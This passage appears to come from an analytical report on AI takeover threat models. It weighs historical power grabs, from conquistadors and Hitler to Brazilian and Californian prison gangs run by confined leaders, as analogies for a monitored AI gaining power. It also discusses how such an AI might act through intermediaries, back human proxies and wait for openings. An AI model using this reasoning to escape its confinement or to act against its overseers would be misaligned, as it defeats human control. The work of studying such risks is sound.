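Muhammad, whom Alexander placed above Hitler, was a merchant from a respected but not dominant clan in Mecca. He began preaching around 610 and after about twelve years had perhaps one or two hundred followers. His uncle protected him from opponents who would have killed him, but the uncle died in 619. In Medina, an oasis to the north, two groups of Arab clans had worn each other out in a long feud and wanted an outside arbiter. Some of their members accepted Islam and invited him, and he moved there in 622. An agreement among the clans made him judge of their disputes. He gained most of his allies from this base, through war, treaties and conversion. He took Mecca in 630, and by his death in 632 most of Arabia acknowledged his leadership. The earliest surviving biographies date from more than a century later, so the details are uncertain.

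People who discuss AI takeover also cite Joseph Stalin, who was a poor speaker compared with his rival Leon Trotsky. In 1922 the Communist Party made him general secretary, a job that other leaders considered dull paperwork. The job let him influence appointments throughout the party, and the officials appointed helped choose the delegates who voted at its congresses. While seriously ill, Lenin, the party's leader, dictated a note recommending that his comrades remove Stalin from the post. They read it after Lenin's death in 1924 but kept Stalin, because Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev wanted his help against Trotsky. Stalin later joined Nikolai Bukharin against those two, then turned on Bukharin, and by the end of 1929 he had no serious rival. He started from a high office in the ruling party, so his case concerns the misuse of granted authority rather than a rise from nothing.

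### The people who could have stopped Hitler

Hitler started with only war medals, an army wage and a talent for speaking that his superiors had noticed and trained. He was therefore weaker at the start than any of the conquistadors, and his case supports premise 1 well.

Hitler relied on other people's authority throughout his career. Mayr gave him his first audiences, and Ludendorff lent his famous name to the 1923 coup. After January 1933, most of the civil service and police obeyed him as they had obeyed earlier chancellors. An AI that people placed in high office because they expected to control it would be in a similar position, but it would no longer be starting without power.

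Hitler exploited old political divisions. The Communists and Social Democrats together won more votes than the Nazis in November 1932, but the Communists treated the Social Democrats as their main enemy. Most conservatives wanted to replace the republic and disagreed only about who should do it.

More people could have stopped Hitler than could have stopped Cortés or Pizarro. The Munich judges could have deported him in 1924. The states could have kept their bans on his public speaking, though the bans might have mattered less once the Depression began. Hindenburg twice refused to make him chancellor in 1932 and could have refused again in January 1933. As president, Hindenburg could also have dismissed him at any time until his own death on 2 August 1934. Hitler then took over the president's powers, and the same day the army's commanders had their soldiers swear obedience to him by name.

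## Prisoners who ran organizations from jail

Hitler could not run his party from prison. It broke into rival groups during his detention in 1924, and he gave up the leadership until after his release. Alves dos Reis planned his fraud in jail but had to be free to carry it out. But from their cells, some inmates in Brazil and California tax drug dealers, settle disputes and give orders that thousands of free people follow. Guards watch these inmates, the state chooses where they sleep, and they can act outside only through other people. This makes them the closest human match to a capable AI that its developers keep confined and monitored.

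### The founding of the PCC

In October 1992 military police stormed Carandiru, a huge prison in the city of São Paulo where inmates were rioting, and killed 111 of them. The state later moved some survivors to a harsh maximum-security prison in Taubaté, run by Carandiru's former warden. Eight prisoners founded the Primeiro Comando da Capital (First Command of the Capital), or PCC, there on 31 August 1993. In their statute, they told prisoners to stay united to prevent another such massacre.

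*Legitimacy in Criminal Governance* (Lessing and Denyer Willis, 2019) describes how the PCC, a prison gang, took over São Paulo's prisons. Its members killed their rivals, then banned theft, rape, crack use and unauthorized violence among inmates. They gave food, medicine and soap to the poorest prisoners and bargained with officials over family visits. Officials tried to weaken the group by moving its leaders to other prisons, but the leaders recruited new members wherever they arrived, which helped the PCC spread through São Paulo's prisons and into other states.

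### The risings of 2001 and 2006

On 18 February 2001, inmates across the state rebelled at the same time to protest another transfer of PCC leaders. *Inside Out* (Lessing 2016) puts the number of prisons at 21, while other accounts give 29. Between 16 and 20 prisoners died. The rebellion made the PCC's control of the prisons obvious, but few people realized that the PCC was also gaining power in the streets.

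In May 2006 the state began moving 765 prisoners it linked to the PCC to a remote prison. From 12 May inmates rioted in about 90 prisons, while members outside attacked police, buses and banks. The city of São Paulo came to a standstill for four days. The attacks ended after officials met in prison with the PCC's leader, Marcos Camacho, known as Marcola. The state government denied making a deal.

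By one widely cited count, 564 people in the state died of gunshot wounds between 12 and 21 May, 59 of them police officers, prison guards or other public employees. Police killed many of the other 505, often in reprisals in poor districts. The PCC's leaders had made the state government talk to them, but none got out of prison.

São Paulo was mostly calm after the 2006 attacks, apart from an outbreak of killings in 2012, and Lessing and Denyer Willis suspect an unspoken truce. Lessing argues in *A Hole at the Center of the State* that prison gangs gain political leverage by withholding violence as well as by starting it. The PCC's leaders could benefit from officials' fear of another attack without ordering one.

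### Marcola's reform

Marcola had taken over in an internal coup in 2002. He later testified that the founders had been killing 80 or 90 inmates a year. He replaced their chain of command with posts that members held in rotation, and encouraged open discussion before decisions. Marcola had a legal motive to play down his own power, but a founder he had removed also testified that the old leaders gave orders without consulting anyone.

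Limiting a leader's power can help a prison gang recruit. David Skarbek (2024) explains in *The political economy of criminal governance* that Californian inmates who join a gang usually commit for life and cannot move away from a leader who abuses them. The founders of Nuestra Familia, a gang from northern California, therefore wrote a constitution that gives a "General" supreme power but lets his captains remove him if they all sign an impeachment.

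The PCC's rotating posts also made it harder to damage by arresting people, because a replacement could take over each job.

### What the seized records contain

In 2012 police arrested a PCC bookkeeper and a member in charge of discipline, and seized their files. A state employee later gave Denyer Willis more than 500 of the files, which cover most of São Paulo state outside the capital region, mainly from September 2011 to October 2012.

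The PCC let dealers pay for drugs after selling them. In about five months it supplied 550 kilograms of crack and 90 kilograms of powder cocaine to roughly 500 dealers in 89 municipalities. It bought crack at 6,500 reais a kilogram and charged dealers 8,500, so it would break even if 23.5 percent of the debt went unpaid. Lessing and Denyer Willis estimate that 14 to 27 percent went unpaid. Most of their estimates are below the break-even point, so the business was probably profitable.

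Its largest operating expense was the vans and buses that took members' families to visit them in prison, which cost about 85,000 reais a month (then about $45,500). Phones, couriers and similar costs came to about 20,000 reais.

The files record 203 punishments, of which 202 were suspensions or expulsions and one was an execution. A member who failed to repay a debt was suspended for 15 days the first time, suspended for 90 days the second time, and expelled the third time. Each record listed earlier punishments, and an expulsion record also had to include the names of the officials who had judged the case. PCC prisoners in other states told Lessing that they could look up a newcomer's history. Newcomers usually reported it themselves because a lie would count against them.

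Lessing and Denyer Willis argue that such mild punishments work because members think the procedure is fair. Other criminals learn little about someone from an arbitrary suspension, but if the gang checks the facts first, they can take the suspension as good evidence that he is unreliable and stop doing business with him, as a bank refuses a loan to someone with a poor credit score. The PCC could therefore discipline a dealer hundreds of kilometres away without sending anyone to hurt him.

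More serious accusations go to tribunals, where imprisoned leaders hear from witnesses and the accused. Residents of poor districts who are not involved in crime also use the tribunals to settle disputes. The PCC banned killings that its tribunals had not approved, which contributed to a fall of about 75 percent in the state's homicide rate. Researchers also credit gun control, policing and an ageing population.

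### Whether members obey from respect or fear

The records are good evidence of how the PCC dealt with debtors, but weaker evidence of why people obeyed it. They cover about a year in one region. Lessing and Denyer Willis acknowledge that members may have carried out other violent punishments without recording them, but think this unlikely because the lists of bad debts include the execution and many milder punishments.

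Researchers disagree about the source of the PCC's authority. The anthropologist Karina Biondi, who studied the PCC inside prison, attributes it entirely to shared norms, while others emphasize fear. The records don't settle the question. Of 63 members expelled over debts, 27 had left their home towns and could not be found. They may have left because expulsion ruined their reputations or because they feared violence.

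Respect and fear probably reinforce each other. A suspension seems mild, but a suspended member who goes to an overcrowded prison may lose the PCC's protection there. Members can think the rules are fair and still know what might happen to them without that protection. The founders killed their rivals before Marcola introduced the milder system, so the records describe an organization that had already won control by force.

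### The Mexican Mafia

The Mexican Mafia relies on fear more openly. Inmates founded it in a California prison for young offenders in 1957. Skarbek cites estimates of about 300 full members and 1,000 associates. Los Angeles has about 21,000 Hispanic street gang members, or 70 for each full member. Those who sell drugs typically pay the Mexican Mafia 25 to 30 percent of their revenue, though they are free and armed. Some of its most senior members have been in Pelican Bay State Prison, more than 700 miles from Los Angeles.

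In 1992 the Mexican Mafia ordered the street gangs to pay these taxes, respect one another's territory and stop drive-by shootings, which were attracting too much police attention. In return it settles their disputes and punishes people who rob them. Gangs under its protection often put the number 13 in their names as a warning to thieves.

In the Asterisk interview *Why We Have Prison Gangs*, Skarbek points out that California had prisons for more than 100 years before it had prison gangs. His *Covenants without the Sword* (2016) argues that inmates create their own forms of government when the official one is inadequate. Gossip and exclusion can be enough to keep order in a small prison where people know one another, but inmates are more likely to need organized groups in a large and diverse one.

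### Why free people pay prisoners

*Governance and Prison Gangs* (Skarbek 2011) explains that dealers pay the Mexican Mafia because they expect to end up one day in the county's jails, where the gang has great power over inmates. Los Angeles County has almost ten million people, but it holds most of its prisoners in a few large jails. In 2004 almost half of the city's parolees returned to prison within three years. A dealer who refuses to pay can expect to meet people loyal to the gang in jail, where he is unarmed and may have no friends. Even if he stays free, he may have a brother or friend inside whom they can attack.

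Skarbek's evidence comes largely from indictments and other court documents, and prosecutors have a reason to emphasize a gang's power. But his theory also makes predictions about who will not pay, which fit the evidence. The Mexican Mafia does not tax Black or white gangs, whose members have their own protectors in jail. It cannot tax Hispanic dealers in Santa Clara County, where Nuestra Familia controls the jails. Embezzlers and jewel thieves can often avoid paying because, unlike drug dealers, they do not have to be visible to customers. Law-abiding people do not pay because they do not expect to go to jail and can call the police.

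The Maravilla gangs of East Los Angeles refused to pay from 1993 to 2006. Other inmates regularly beat and stabbed their members in jail, as the theory predicts, but the gangs kept refusing, so even a credible threat does not always produce obedience.

A former drug boss in Rio de Janeiro gave Lessing the same explanation, saying that people have to answer in prison for what they do outside. Lessing modeled this relationship mathematically and found that imprisoning more people can make a prison gang stronger. A simplified example shows why. Suppose a dealer would pay $10,000 to avoid a jail term served under the gang's protection and $50,000 to avoid one served as its enemy. If he has a 20 percent chance of going to jail, his expected cost is $2,000 if he obeys the gang and $10,000 if he refuses, so he is better off obeying if the gang charges him less than $8,000.

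| Situation | Chance of jail if he obeys | Chance of jail if he refuses | Most he would pay the gang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a crackdown | 20% | 20% | $8,000 |
| Police arrest more dealers of every kind | 50% | 50% | $20,000 |
| Police arrest more of those who obey | 50% | 20% | $5,000 |

In this example, a crackdown weakens the gang only if police can tell which dealers obey it. They usually can't, because dealers who pay the gang and dealers who refuse sell the same drugs on similar streets. Harsher prisons can also help the gang by making its protection more valuable.

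Lessing's *Counterproductive punishment* (2017) argues that sharp rises in imprisonment can give prison gangs much more power outside prison. He found this pattern in California, El Salvador and São Paulo. Three cases cannot establish that imprisonment was the cause, especially since he chose places where powerful prison gangs had emerged. Drug markets were also changing over the same years.

### What the leaders depend on

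Mass imprisonment supplies prison gangs with recruits and makes their threats credible. São Paulo's prison population grew from about 55,000 in the mid-1990s to more than 237,000 in 2016. Latin American prisons often have few staff per inmate, and officials let prisoners do much of the daily management. Officials also commonly place new arrivals by gang, often judging affiliation by their home neighbourhood. This prevents killings between rivals, but it puts first-time offenders under a gang's control.

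Leaders also need other people to get messages in and out. Visitors and released prisoners carry them, and corrupt staff have often let in smuggled phones. The PCC has a separate unit for its lawyers, whom it calls "neckties". Shortly before the 2006 attacks, a technician who had recorded a closed congressional hearing about the PCC sold a copy for 200 reais to lawyers linked to the group. In 2022 a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted a lawyer of helping Mexican Mafia members run their business in the county's jails. States could reduce such contact by cutting off visits and private meetings with lawyers, but prisoners with no gang ties also need both.

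Drug dealers cannot sue a supplier who cheats them or report stolen cocaine to the police, because their trade is illegal. They therefore have few alternatives to a gang that settles disputes and enforces agreements. This is why the Mexican Mafia can tax drug dealers more easily than shopkeepers.

### What isolating leaders achieved

Isolating leaders worked badly when officials moved them into prisons full of potential recruits, as São Paulo did in the 1990s. Small Arms Survey (2010) describes a different problem in Texas, where judges gave five members of the Barrio Azteca gang life sentences. The gang was already based in prison, so the sentences might do little to stop it from operating.

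California held men it identified as gang leaders alone in windowless cells at Pelican Bay, some for more than a decade. In one corridor, four men whom officials linked to rival gangs could still talk to each other. They called for a truce between racial groups in 2012 and a hunger strike in 2013. About 30,000 prisoners across the state joined the strike on its first day. Their demands included an end to long-term isolation. In 2015 California settled a lawsuit by agreeing to stop isolating prisoners indefinitely just for belonging to a gang.

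In February 2019 São Paulo moved Marcola and 21 other prisoners to federal prisons with much tighter controls. Many people feared attacks like those of 2006, but none followed. In 2024 several senior leaders reportedly tried to expel Marcola, and most of the PCC outside prison sided with him. Isolating the leaders may have made such quarrels harder to settle, but it did not stop the PCC from growing.

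El Salvador has gone furthest, arresting more than 80,000 people since March 2022 and almost completely cutting many of them off from their families and lawyers. The gangs lost most of their power in the streets, and the official homicide rate fell to one of the lowest in the Americas. Lessing's model assumes that gangs control life inside prison and that people outside can still receive their orders. El Salvador's crackdown is consistent with that model and shows that a government can break a prison gang's hold if it is willing to remove both conditions. Human rights groups have documented hundreds of deaths in custody and the imprisonment of thousands of people with no known gang ties.

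### The PCC in 2025 and 2026

The PCC had about 29,000 initiated members in 2018, and more recent estimates are around 40,000. *PCC amplia presença internacional e passa a ser identificado em 36 países* (Diário do Nordeste, 2026) reports that prosecutors in São Paulo have identified members in 36 countries, eight more than in their previous survey. Having members in a country does not mean the PCC has much power there. Its growth in the Amazon looks more substantial. *PCC na Amazônia* (Pirovani, 2026) describes research that found the group in 120 municipalities there, a third more than in 2025. In the region, it focuses on cocaine export routes to Europe and Africa and leaves much of the local retail trade alone.

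In August 2025 Brazilian authorities said that a network linked to the PCC had moved 52 billion reais through about 1,000 petrol stations over four years and had put money into investment funds. *Alvos da PF ligados ao PCC movimentaram R$ 10 bilhões* (Levorato 2026) reports that targets of another investigation had moved 10 billion reais. These sums are not profits, and they may count the same money more than once, because money launderers may move it through several accounts.

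On 5 June 2026 the United States designated the PCC and its rival, Comando Vermelho (Red Command), as foreign terrorist organizations. This makes it a crime under American law to knowingly give the PCC money or other material support. Brazil's government had tried to prevent the designation, fearing American military action or sanctions against banks that unknowingly served gang members, according to Arab News' *US intends to designate two Brazilian gangs as ‘terrorist organizations’, Rubio says*. Correio do Povo's *EUA e aliados anunciam medidas contra PCC* reports that in September the United States and allied governments announced asset freezes and visa restrictions against the PCC and other groups.

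The prisoners who founded the PCC did not plan all of this from Taubaté. Several had died or been expelled before it became an international business, and many of the people who now run its finances are not in prison.

### Abdullah Öcalan

Öcalan's influence from prison has a different origin. He helped found the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in 1978 and from 1984 led its war against the Turkish state, which killed around 40,000 people. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya in 1999, and Turkey has held him ever since on the island of İmralı, where he was the only prisoner for about ten years.

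On 27 February 2025 politicians from a pro-Kurdish party read out Öcalan's call for the PKK to disarm and dissolve. The PKK declared a ceasefire two days later and announced its dissolution on 12 May. In July thirty of its fighters burned their weapons at a ceremony in northern Iraq. Öcalan could not have punished anyone who refused, since his followers were mostly in mountains outside Turkey's control and did not expect to be imprisoned with him.

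They listened because he had led them for two decades before his capture. He kept some of his authority through his prison writings, which the PKK adopted as its ideology. The war was also going badly for the PKK, so its commanders may have wanted a way to end it. The Turkish government wanted them to hear this message too, and let the politicians visit him to collect it. His case shows that authority can survive 26 years of confinement, but it doesn't show that a prisoner can build authority from nothing or use it against his jailers' wishes.

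### Starting assets, borrowed authority and missed chances

The PCC's founders started with less than almost anyone else in these cases because they were in prison. But they had bodies, a reputation for violence and access to other inmates. The founders of the Mexican Mafia were in much the same position. Both groups strongly support premise 1, that weak people have gained great power, although neither has taken over a government.

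Neither gang had a patron. The prison system served as their host institution in an unusual sense, because it brought them recruits at public expense and put the people they would later tax within reach. The gangs seized their power over other inmates, though officials often found it convenient to let them keep order.

Imprisoned leaders exploited the hostility between prisoners and the state, which the Carandiru massacre had made much worse in Brazil. In Los Angeles, the Mexican Mafia also benefited from rivalries between street gangs, because it could offer to settle them.

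Brazilian officials had their best chance to stop the PCC in the 1990s, when it was in only a few prisons. They could have kept its leaders away from new recruits and given inmates the safety and basic supplies that the PCC used to win acceptance of its rule. Instead, the state government publicly denied for several years that the PCC existed. By 2006, the PCC kept order in prisons and poor districts, and the state was not ready to take over that role if it removed the group.

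## Comparing the successes with attempts that failed

The PCC began with eight prisoners, while Albuquerque began with six ships and a king's support. The table below compares ten of the cases, with years measured from each actor's first serious attempt to a high point, such as the fall of Tenochtitlan for Cortés or the chancellorship for Hitler.

| Actor | Starting resources | Patron or host institution | Division exploited | Years to peak | Share of the final force or following the actor brought | What ended or limited it |
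|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés | several hundred armed men, ships, horses | governor of Cuba, later the Spanish king | Tlaxcala's war with the Aztecs | 2.5 | 0.1 to 0.4% | the king gave the government of Mexico to others |
| Pizarro | 180 men, 37 horses, a royal licence | Spanish Crown | Inca civil war | 9 | all of it at Cajamarca, perhaps 0.3% in 1537 | war with Almagro's party, then the Crown |
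| Albuquerque | six ships, about 500 men | king of Portugal | Bijapur against Vijayanagara | 8 | about two thirds at Hormuz in 1515 | defeat at Aden, dismissal |
| Voigt | a captain's uniform | Prussian army | none | less than a day | 1 man of about 11 | his prisoners reached a real guardhouse |
| Reis | a small office, a few partners | Bank of Portugal | none | 1 | does not apply | notes with matching numbers |
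| False Dmitry | literacy, a claim to a dead prince's name | Polish nobles and king | Godunovs against other nobles | 2 | no troops of his own | nobles killed him after 11 months |
| Hubbard | a magazine readership | a magazine, later the law on religion | none | 43, after his death | almost none | customers could leave |
| Hong | schooling, a large clan | none at first | Hakka against their neighbours, Chinese against Manchus | 10 | 3 people of about 500,000 | a split in 1856, then Zeng's army |
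| Hitler | an army wage, a talent for speaking | German army, then the presidency | a divided left, quarrelling conservatives | 14 | 1 man; 13.7 million votes in July 1932 | defeat in the Second World War |
| PCC founders | eight prisoners | São Paulo's prisons | prisoners against the state | over 30, still growing | 8 people of about 40,000 | no control of any government |

Nearly all of these actors worked through a patron or an institution that already existed. Hong came closest to doing without one, but he relied on congregations that Feng had built. Most also supplied only a tiny part of the strength they ended up with. Of the three conquerors, Albuquerque brought the largest share of his own army and gained the least territory.

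Con artists and conquerors needed opposite things from their targets. Voigt and Reis succeeded because institutions were working normally. Soldiers obeyed a man they took for a captain, and a printer trusted letters that looked official. Cortés needed a country whose peoples hated one another. A society could therefore protect itself against conquest like Cortés's by reducing its internal divisions, but this would not make it safer from fraud like Reis's.

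The people who borrowed an institution's authority rose within two years and lost everything within about another year. Hong, Hubbard and the PCC's founders spent ten years or more building their own organizations, which lasted longer.

These patterns all come from people who gained power, so they can't show why those people succeeded when others failed. Many who failed may also have had patrons and divided enemies.

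### Narváez and de Soto in Florida

Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast in 1520, later got a royal licence to conquer Florida. He left Spain in June 1527 with five ships and about 600 men, roughly as many men as Cortés had taken to Mexico. He lost many of them to storms and desertion in the Caribbean. In the spring of 1528 he landed near Tampa Bay and marched inland with about 300 men. His ships went ahead to find a harbour, and the two groups never met again.

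Narváez found no rich cities. After months of illness and fighting, 242 men reached the coast at Apalachee Bay, according to CNM's *The Conquest of Tenochtitlàn*. They built five rafts and set off for Mexico, which they thought was close. Narváez drowned along with most of the others. Four survivors reached Mexico City about eight years after the landing.

Hernando de Soto is a better comparison because he had already taken part in a successful conquest. He was one of the captains who invited Atahualpa to the square at Cajamarca. In 1539 he landed in Florida with 600 men and 300 horses, according to the National Park Service's *Hernando de Soto*. That was more than three times as many men as Pizarro had at Cajamarca and about eight times as many horses as he had shipped from Panama.

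De Soto landed without an interpreter but soon found Juan Ortiz, a survivor of Narváez's expedition who had lived among local people for years. He also had some idea of what had gone wrong on that expedition because he had read the survivors' story before he sailed, according to the Florida Center for Instructional Technology's *The Misadventures of Pánfilo de Narváez and Nuñez de Cabeza de Vaca*.

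De Soto used the method that had worked in Peru. The National Park Service's *Hernando De Soto's Expedition* describes how he kidnapped chiefs to guarantee his passage through their territory, took their people's stores of corn and forced the men to carry his supplies. But each chief could command only his own people, so the Spaniards had to seize another once they left his territory. No chief had the authority to keep distant armies at home, as Atahualpa had done.

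De Soto's army killed about 2,500 people at a town called Mabila, according to NCpedia, and gained nothing from it. He died of a fever in 1542. According to the National Park Service's *De Soto Expedition*, about 311 of the expedition's 700 people survived, and they had found neither riches nor a place to settle.

De Soto had local divisions to exploit. In what is now Arkansas, the chief of Casqui joined him in attacking a rival chief. But neither chief had an empire's roads, storehouses and tribute system for the Spaniards to take over, and there was no gold to attract reinforcements. The Spaniards had similar trouble with the Maya, who lived in many small states. They needed about twenty years to get a firm hold on northern Yucatán and did not conquer the last Maya kingdom until 1697.

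De Soto had more experience and cunning than Pizarro had in 1532, and better equipment, but he still failed. This counts against the idea that experience and cunning explain the conquests.

### William Walker and the 2020 landing in Venezuela

William Walker, an American lawyer and journalist, did find a state he could take over. In 1854 he had failed to seize part of north-western Mexico with a small private army. In 1855 the Liberals of Nicaragua, who were losing a civil war against the Conservatives, hired him to bring American fighters. He landed that June with about 60 men.

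In October he captured Granada, the Conservative capital, and became head of the army under a president he controlled. In July 1856, after a rigged election, he made himself president. Much as in Mexico and Peru, a foreigner allied with a local faction during a civil war and then gained power over his hosts.

But Walker had given all his opponents a reason to unite. His former Liberal allies turned against him, and Costa Rica, Honduras, El Salvador and Guatemala sent troops. He had also seized the property of a steamship company that carried his recruits and supplies, making an enemy of its owner, the millionaire Cornelius Vanderbilt. Costa Rican soldiers, with help from Vanderbilt's agents, captured the river steamers and cut Walker off. He surrendered to the US Navy in May 1857. He kept trying to return until a Honduran firing squad shot him in 1860.

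Jordan Goudreau, a former American special forces soldier who ran a small security company, helped organize a force of Venezuelan deserters in Colombia. They planned to capture President Nicolás Maduro and hoped soldiers inside Venezuela would join them. On 3 and 4 May 2020, about 60 men, including two American veterans, tried to land from two boats. Venezuelan forces killed several and captured most of the rest.

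Maduro's government had known about the plan for weeks. One of its leading politicians had talked about the camps on television, and the Associated Press published a long account of the plot two days before the landing. Venezuelan opposition figures had signed a contract with Goudreau in 2019 but then backed out. So the attackers had no patron, no surprise and no organized allies in the country. Sixty men had been enough for Walker because an allied Nicaraguan army was waiting for them.

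These four attempts failed for different reasons. Narváez and de Soto found no state to take over, Walker's enemies united, and the men in the boats had nobody to meet them. This suggests that success needs several conditions at once. If it needed four, and each was independently present half the time, only one attempt in sixteen would have all four.

### How often coups succeed

No one seems to have compiled a full list of attempts by outsiders to take over countries, but political scientists have done so for coups. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive. An attempt succeeds if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The paper lists 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7 percent) succeeded.

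The success rate has stayed near one half as Powell and Thyne have added cases. An analysis titled *coups and regimes* uses an updated version of their data with 491 attempts, of which 245 (49.9 percent) succeeded. The rate varies widely between countries. Syria had 8 successes in 12 attempts, and Venezuela had none in 13. They added an attempt in Niger as recently as 29 August 2026.

A success rate of one half is far too high an estimate for an actor who starts with nothing. A colonel who attempts a coup already has troops, a rank and access to important buildings, and the definition of a coup excludes anyone without such a position. When Powell and Thyne checked earlier lists of coups, they removed 153 cases of rebel fighting and 18 efforts by foreign governments or mercenaries. Walker's invasion would not have counted as a coup, and the Venezuelan landing probably wouldn't have either.

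They also left out plots and rumours, partly because governments sometimes invent them to justify arrests. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which does count conspiracies, lists 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies from 1945 to early 2026. About 54 percent of attempts succeeded, but the rate falls to 41 percent if conspiracies count as failures. The rate for all coup plots must be lower still, because most plots that are quietly abandoned never become known.

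The coups that are attempted are also the more promising ones, because an officer who finds that his colleagues won't join him usually gives up. The coup data still give a rough upper limit on how often outsiders would succeed. If people with troops inside the capital fail about half the time, outsiders with the same skill should do worse.

### Whether the conquistadors are cherry-picked

In an essay on the conquistadors published by AI Impacts, Kokotajlo responds to the charge of cherry-picking. He argues that three such conquests are too many for coincidence, that dozens of lesser conquerors followed, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures for each success. The Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, and there was only one Indian Ocean for the Portuguese to try to control.

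How convincing this is depends on the number of attempts. Suppose luck alone gave each expedition a 5 percent chance of a spectacular conquest. With only three expeditions, the chance that all three succeeded would be one in 8,000. With twenty, the chance of at least three successes would be about 8 percent, and with forty it would be about 32 percent.

There were certainly more than three failures. Besides Narváez and de Soto, Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón took about 600 people to the Atlantic coast of North America in 1526, and only about 150 came back. Francisco Vásquez de Coronado spent two years searching what is now the American Southwest and found no gold. Gonzalo Pizarro lost most of his men east of the Andes. Chinese fleets drove the Portuguese from the coast near Canton in 1521 and 1522. But there were also other successes, such as Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada's conquest of the Muisca of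 highland Colombia in 1537 with fewer than 200 surviving men.

Kokotajlo could reply that Narváez and Coronado never lost to an empire because they never found one. That is a fair reason to leave them out when asking whether a small force can beat a large state. But an estimate of how likely a weak newcomer is to gain great power should include them, because failing to find an opportunity is one of the main ways to fail.

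Kokotajlo is probably right that luck alone does not explain the cluster. The three conquerors all had ships, steel weapons and support from a crown, and Pizarro could copy what Cortés had done. The cluster shows that they had some advantage in common, but not that the advantage was cunning, and it can't be used to estimate how often someone without ships and steel would succeed.

### What a biased list can still prove

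One real case is enough to show that a small actor can gain great power from a weak starting position, even if the case was chosen because it succeeded. But we can't estimate the odds from successes alone, however many we collect, because the failed attempts are missing. In the same way, interviewing more lottery winners wouldn't help us estimate the odds of winning without a count of the losing tickets.

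In the same way, adding more successful conquerors to the list makes the precedent argument feel stronger without bringing anyone closer to a probability.

A low base rate matters less if there are many attempts. If each of *n* independent attempts has a probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 100 attempts at 1 percent each, that is about 63 percent.

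Attempts are independent if the result of one doesn't change the chances of the others. Real attempts may not be independent, because they can share a flaw. If 100 plotters all rely on the same forged seal, and the guards know what the real one looks like, all 100 will fail. A failure can also warn the defenders, which can make later attempts harder. Each row of the next table assumes a 1 percent chance of success, either averaged over all the attempts or for the first one.

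| How 100 attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent, 1 percent each | 63% |
| Even odds that the method can't work at all; otherwise 2 percent each | 43% |
| One chance in ten that the defences are weak, and then 10 percent each; otherwise no chance | 10% |
| Each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a twentieth | 18% |
| Each failure halves the next attempt's chance | 2% |

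The same 1 percent can mean anything from probable success to near-certain failure. The historical cases include both kinds of dependence. Narváez had wronged a Florida chief, who took revenge on Ortiz and other Spaniards. Nicaragua's neighbours had watched Walker take the country and were ready when he came back.

Attackers also learn from failure, which can make their later attempts more likely to succeed. Pizarro needed three voyages to reach the Inca Empire, and Hitler gave up on armed revolt after his coup failed in 1923. Repeated attempts are most dangerous when the attacker survives each failure and the defenders don't hear about it. A failed swindler can often start again in another town, but Walker's enemies knew who he was.

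### Talent and occasion

If a rare talent for politics explains the successes, an AI with more of that talent would probably succeed more often. Some sceptics doubt that such a talent exists, because famous politicians typically rose to power only once or twice, and it is hard to name anyone who did it repeatedly in different political systems. Luck is a poor explanation for a chess champion who beats strong players year after year, but a politician who reached the top may simply have suited the circumstances of the time.

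The sceptics also argue that skill has a lower ceiling in some activities than in others. Perfect play in noughts and crosses is easy to learn, while chess rewards ability far beyond what most people can reach. Activities with very high ceilings tend to have fixed rules and clear feedback. Politics has neither, and people resist when they notice someone manipulating them.

The people in this section who tried more than once mostly fit this view. De Soto prospered in Peru but failed in Florida. Walker failed in Mexico, succeeded for a while in Nicaragua, and then failed again. Napoleon is the best counterexample. He escaped from exile in 1815, landed in France with about 1,000 men and won over the troops sent to stop him, though he was returning to a country he had ruled and an army that was largely his own. Repeat attempts are also an imperfect test, because successful rulers have no reason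 to start again from nothing and unsuccessful ones often die.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* accepts that Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, but argues that an AI could also fail for years while waiting for an opportunity. It adds that a cleverer actor needs less luck, and that an AI could back several human proxies and concentrate on those who made progress. It also argues that an open, calculating desire for power is rare in general but common among dictators, which suggests that dictators gained power partly by seeking it.

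That last argument also needs to be checked against failed revolutionaries, because ambition and written plans may be just as common among them, though their writings are mostly forgotten. If so, planning explains who makes an attempt but not who succeeds. Backing several people has the same weakness as making repeated attempts, since the proxies might all fail for the same reason. A proxy who did win a country would also have little need to keep obeying his backer. The point about waiting is stronger. Lenin could wait because he lived abroad, out of reach of the Russian police, and an actor that can wait safely will meet more opportunities than one that can't.

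Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, measured how national leaders affect economic growth by studying 57 who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths has nothing to do with the state of the economy, so a shift in growth afterwards probably comes from the change of leader. Jones and Olken compared the change in growth after each death with how much growth normally varied in that country.

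Economic growth changed more around these deaths than chance would explain. The estimates imply that a leader one standard deviation better raises annual growth by 1.5 percentage points. The effect appeared in autocracies but not in democracies, and was strongest where no party or legislature could restrain the ruler.

*Hit or Miss?* (2009) compared assassinations that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Small accidents often decide whether an attempt succeeds. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb exploded beside where he had been speaking. The paper found that countries were 13 percentage points more likely to become democracies after an assassin killed an autocrat than after an attempt failed.

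Later work supports the general result but not every part of it. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, shuffled the order in which leaders had served and tested whether the real order matched economic ups and downs better than the shuffled ones did. They too found that national leaders matter, especially outside democracies. They also found that sports coaches clearly matter, but found little evidence that chief executives affect how their companies perform. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to identify which national leaders had been good for growth and found a statistically significant effect for only a few. It is therefore easier to show that leaders differ than to identify the talented ones.

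Judgements about individuals also depend on when they are made. The historian Marc Levinson, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Judging leadership is not a science*, gives the example of Jack Welch, who looked like the best manager of his age when he retired from General Electric in 2001. Seven years later, the lending business he had built nearly ruined the company. Walker would likewise have looked like a second Cortés if judged in the autumn of 1856.

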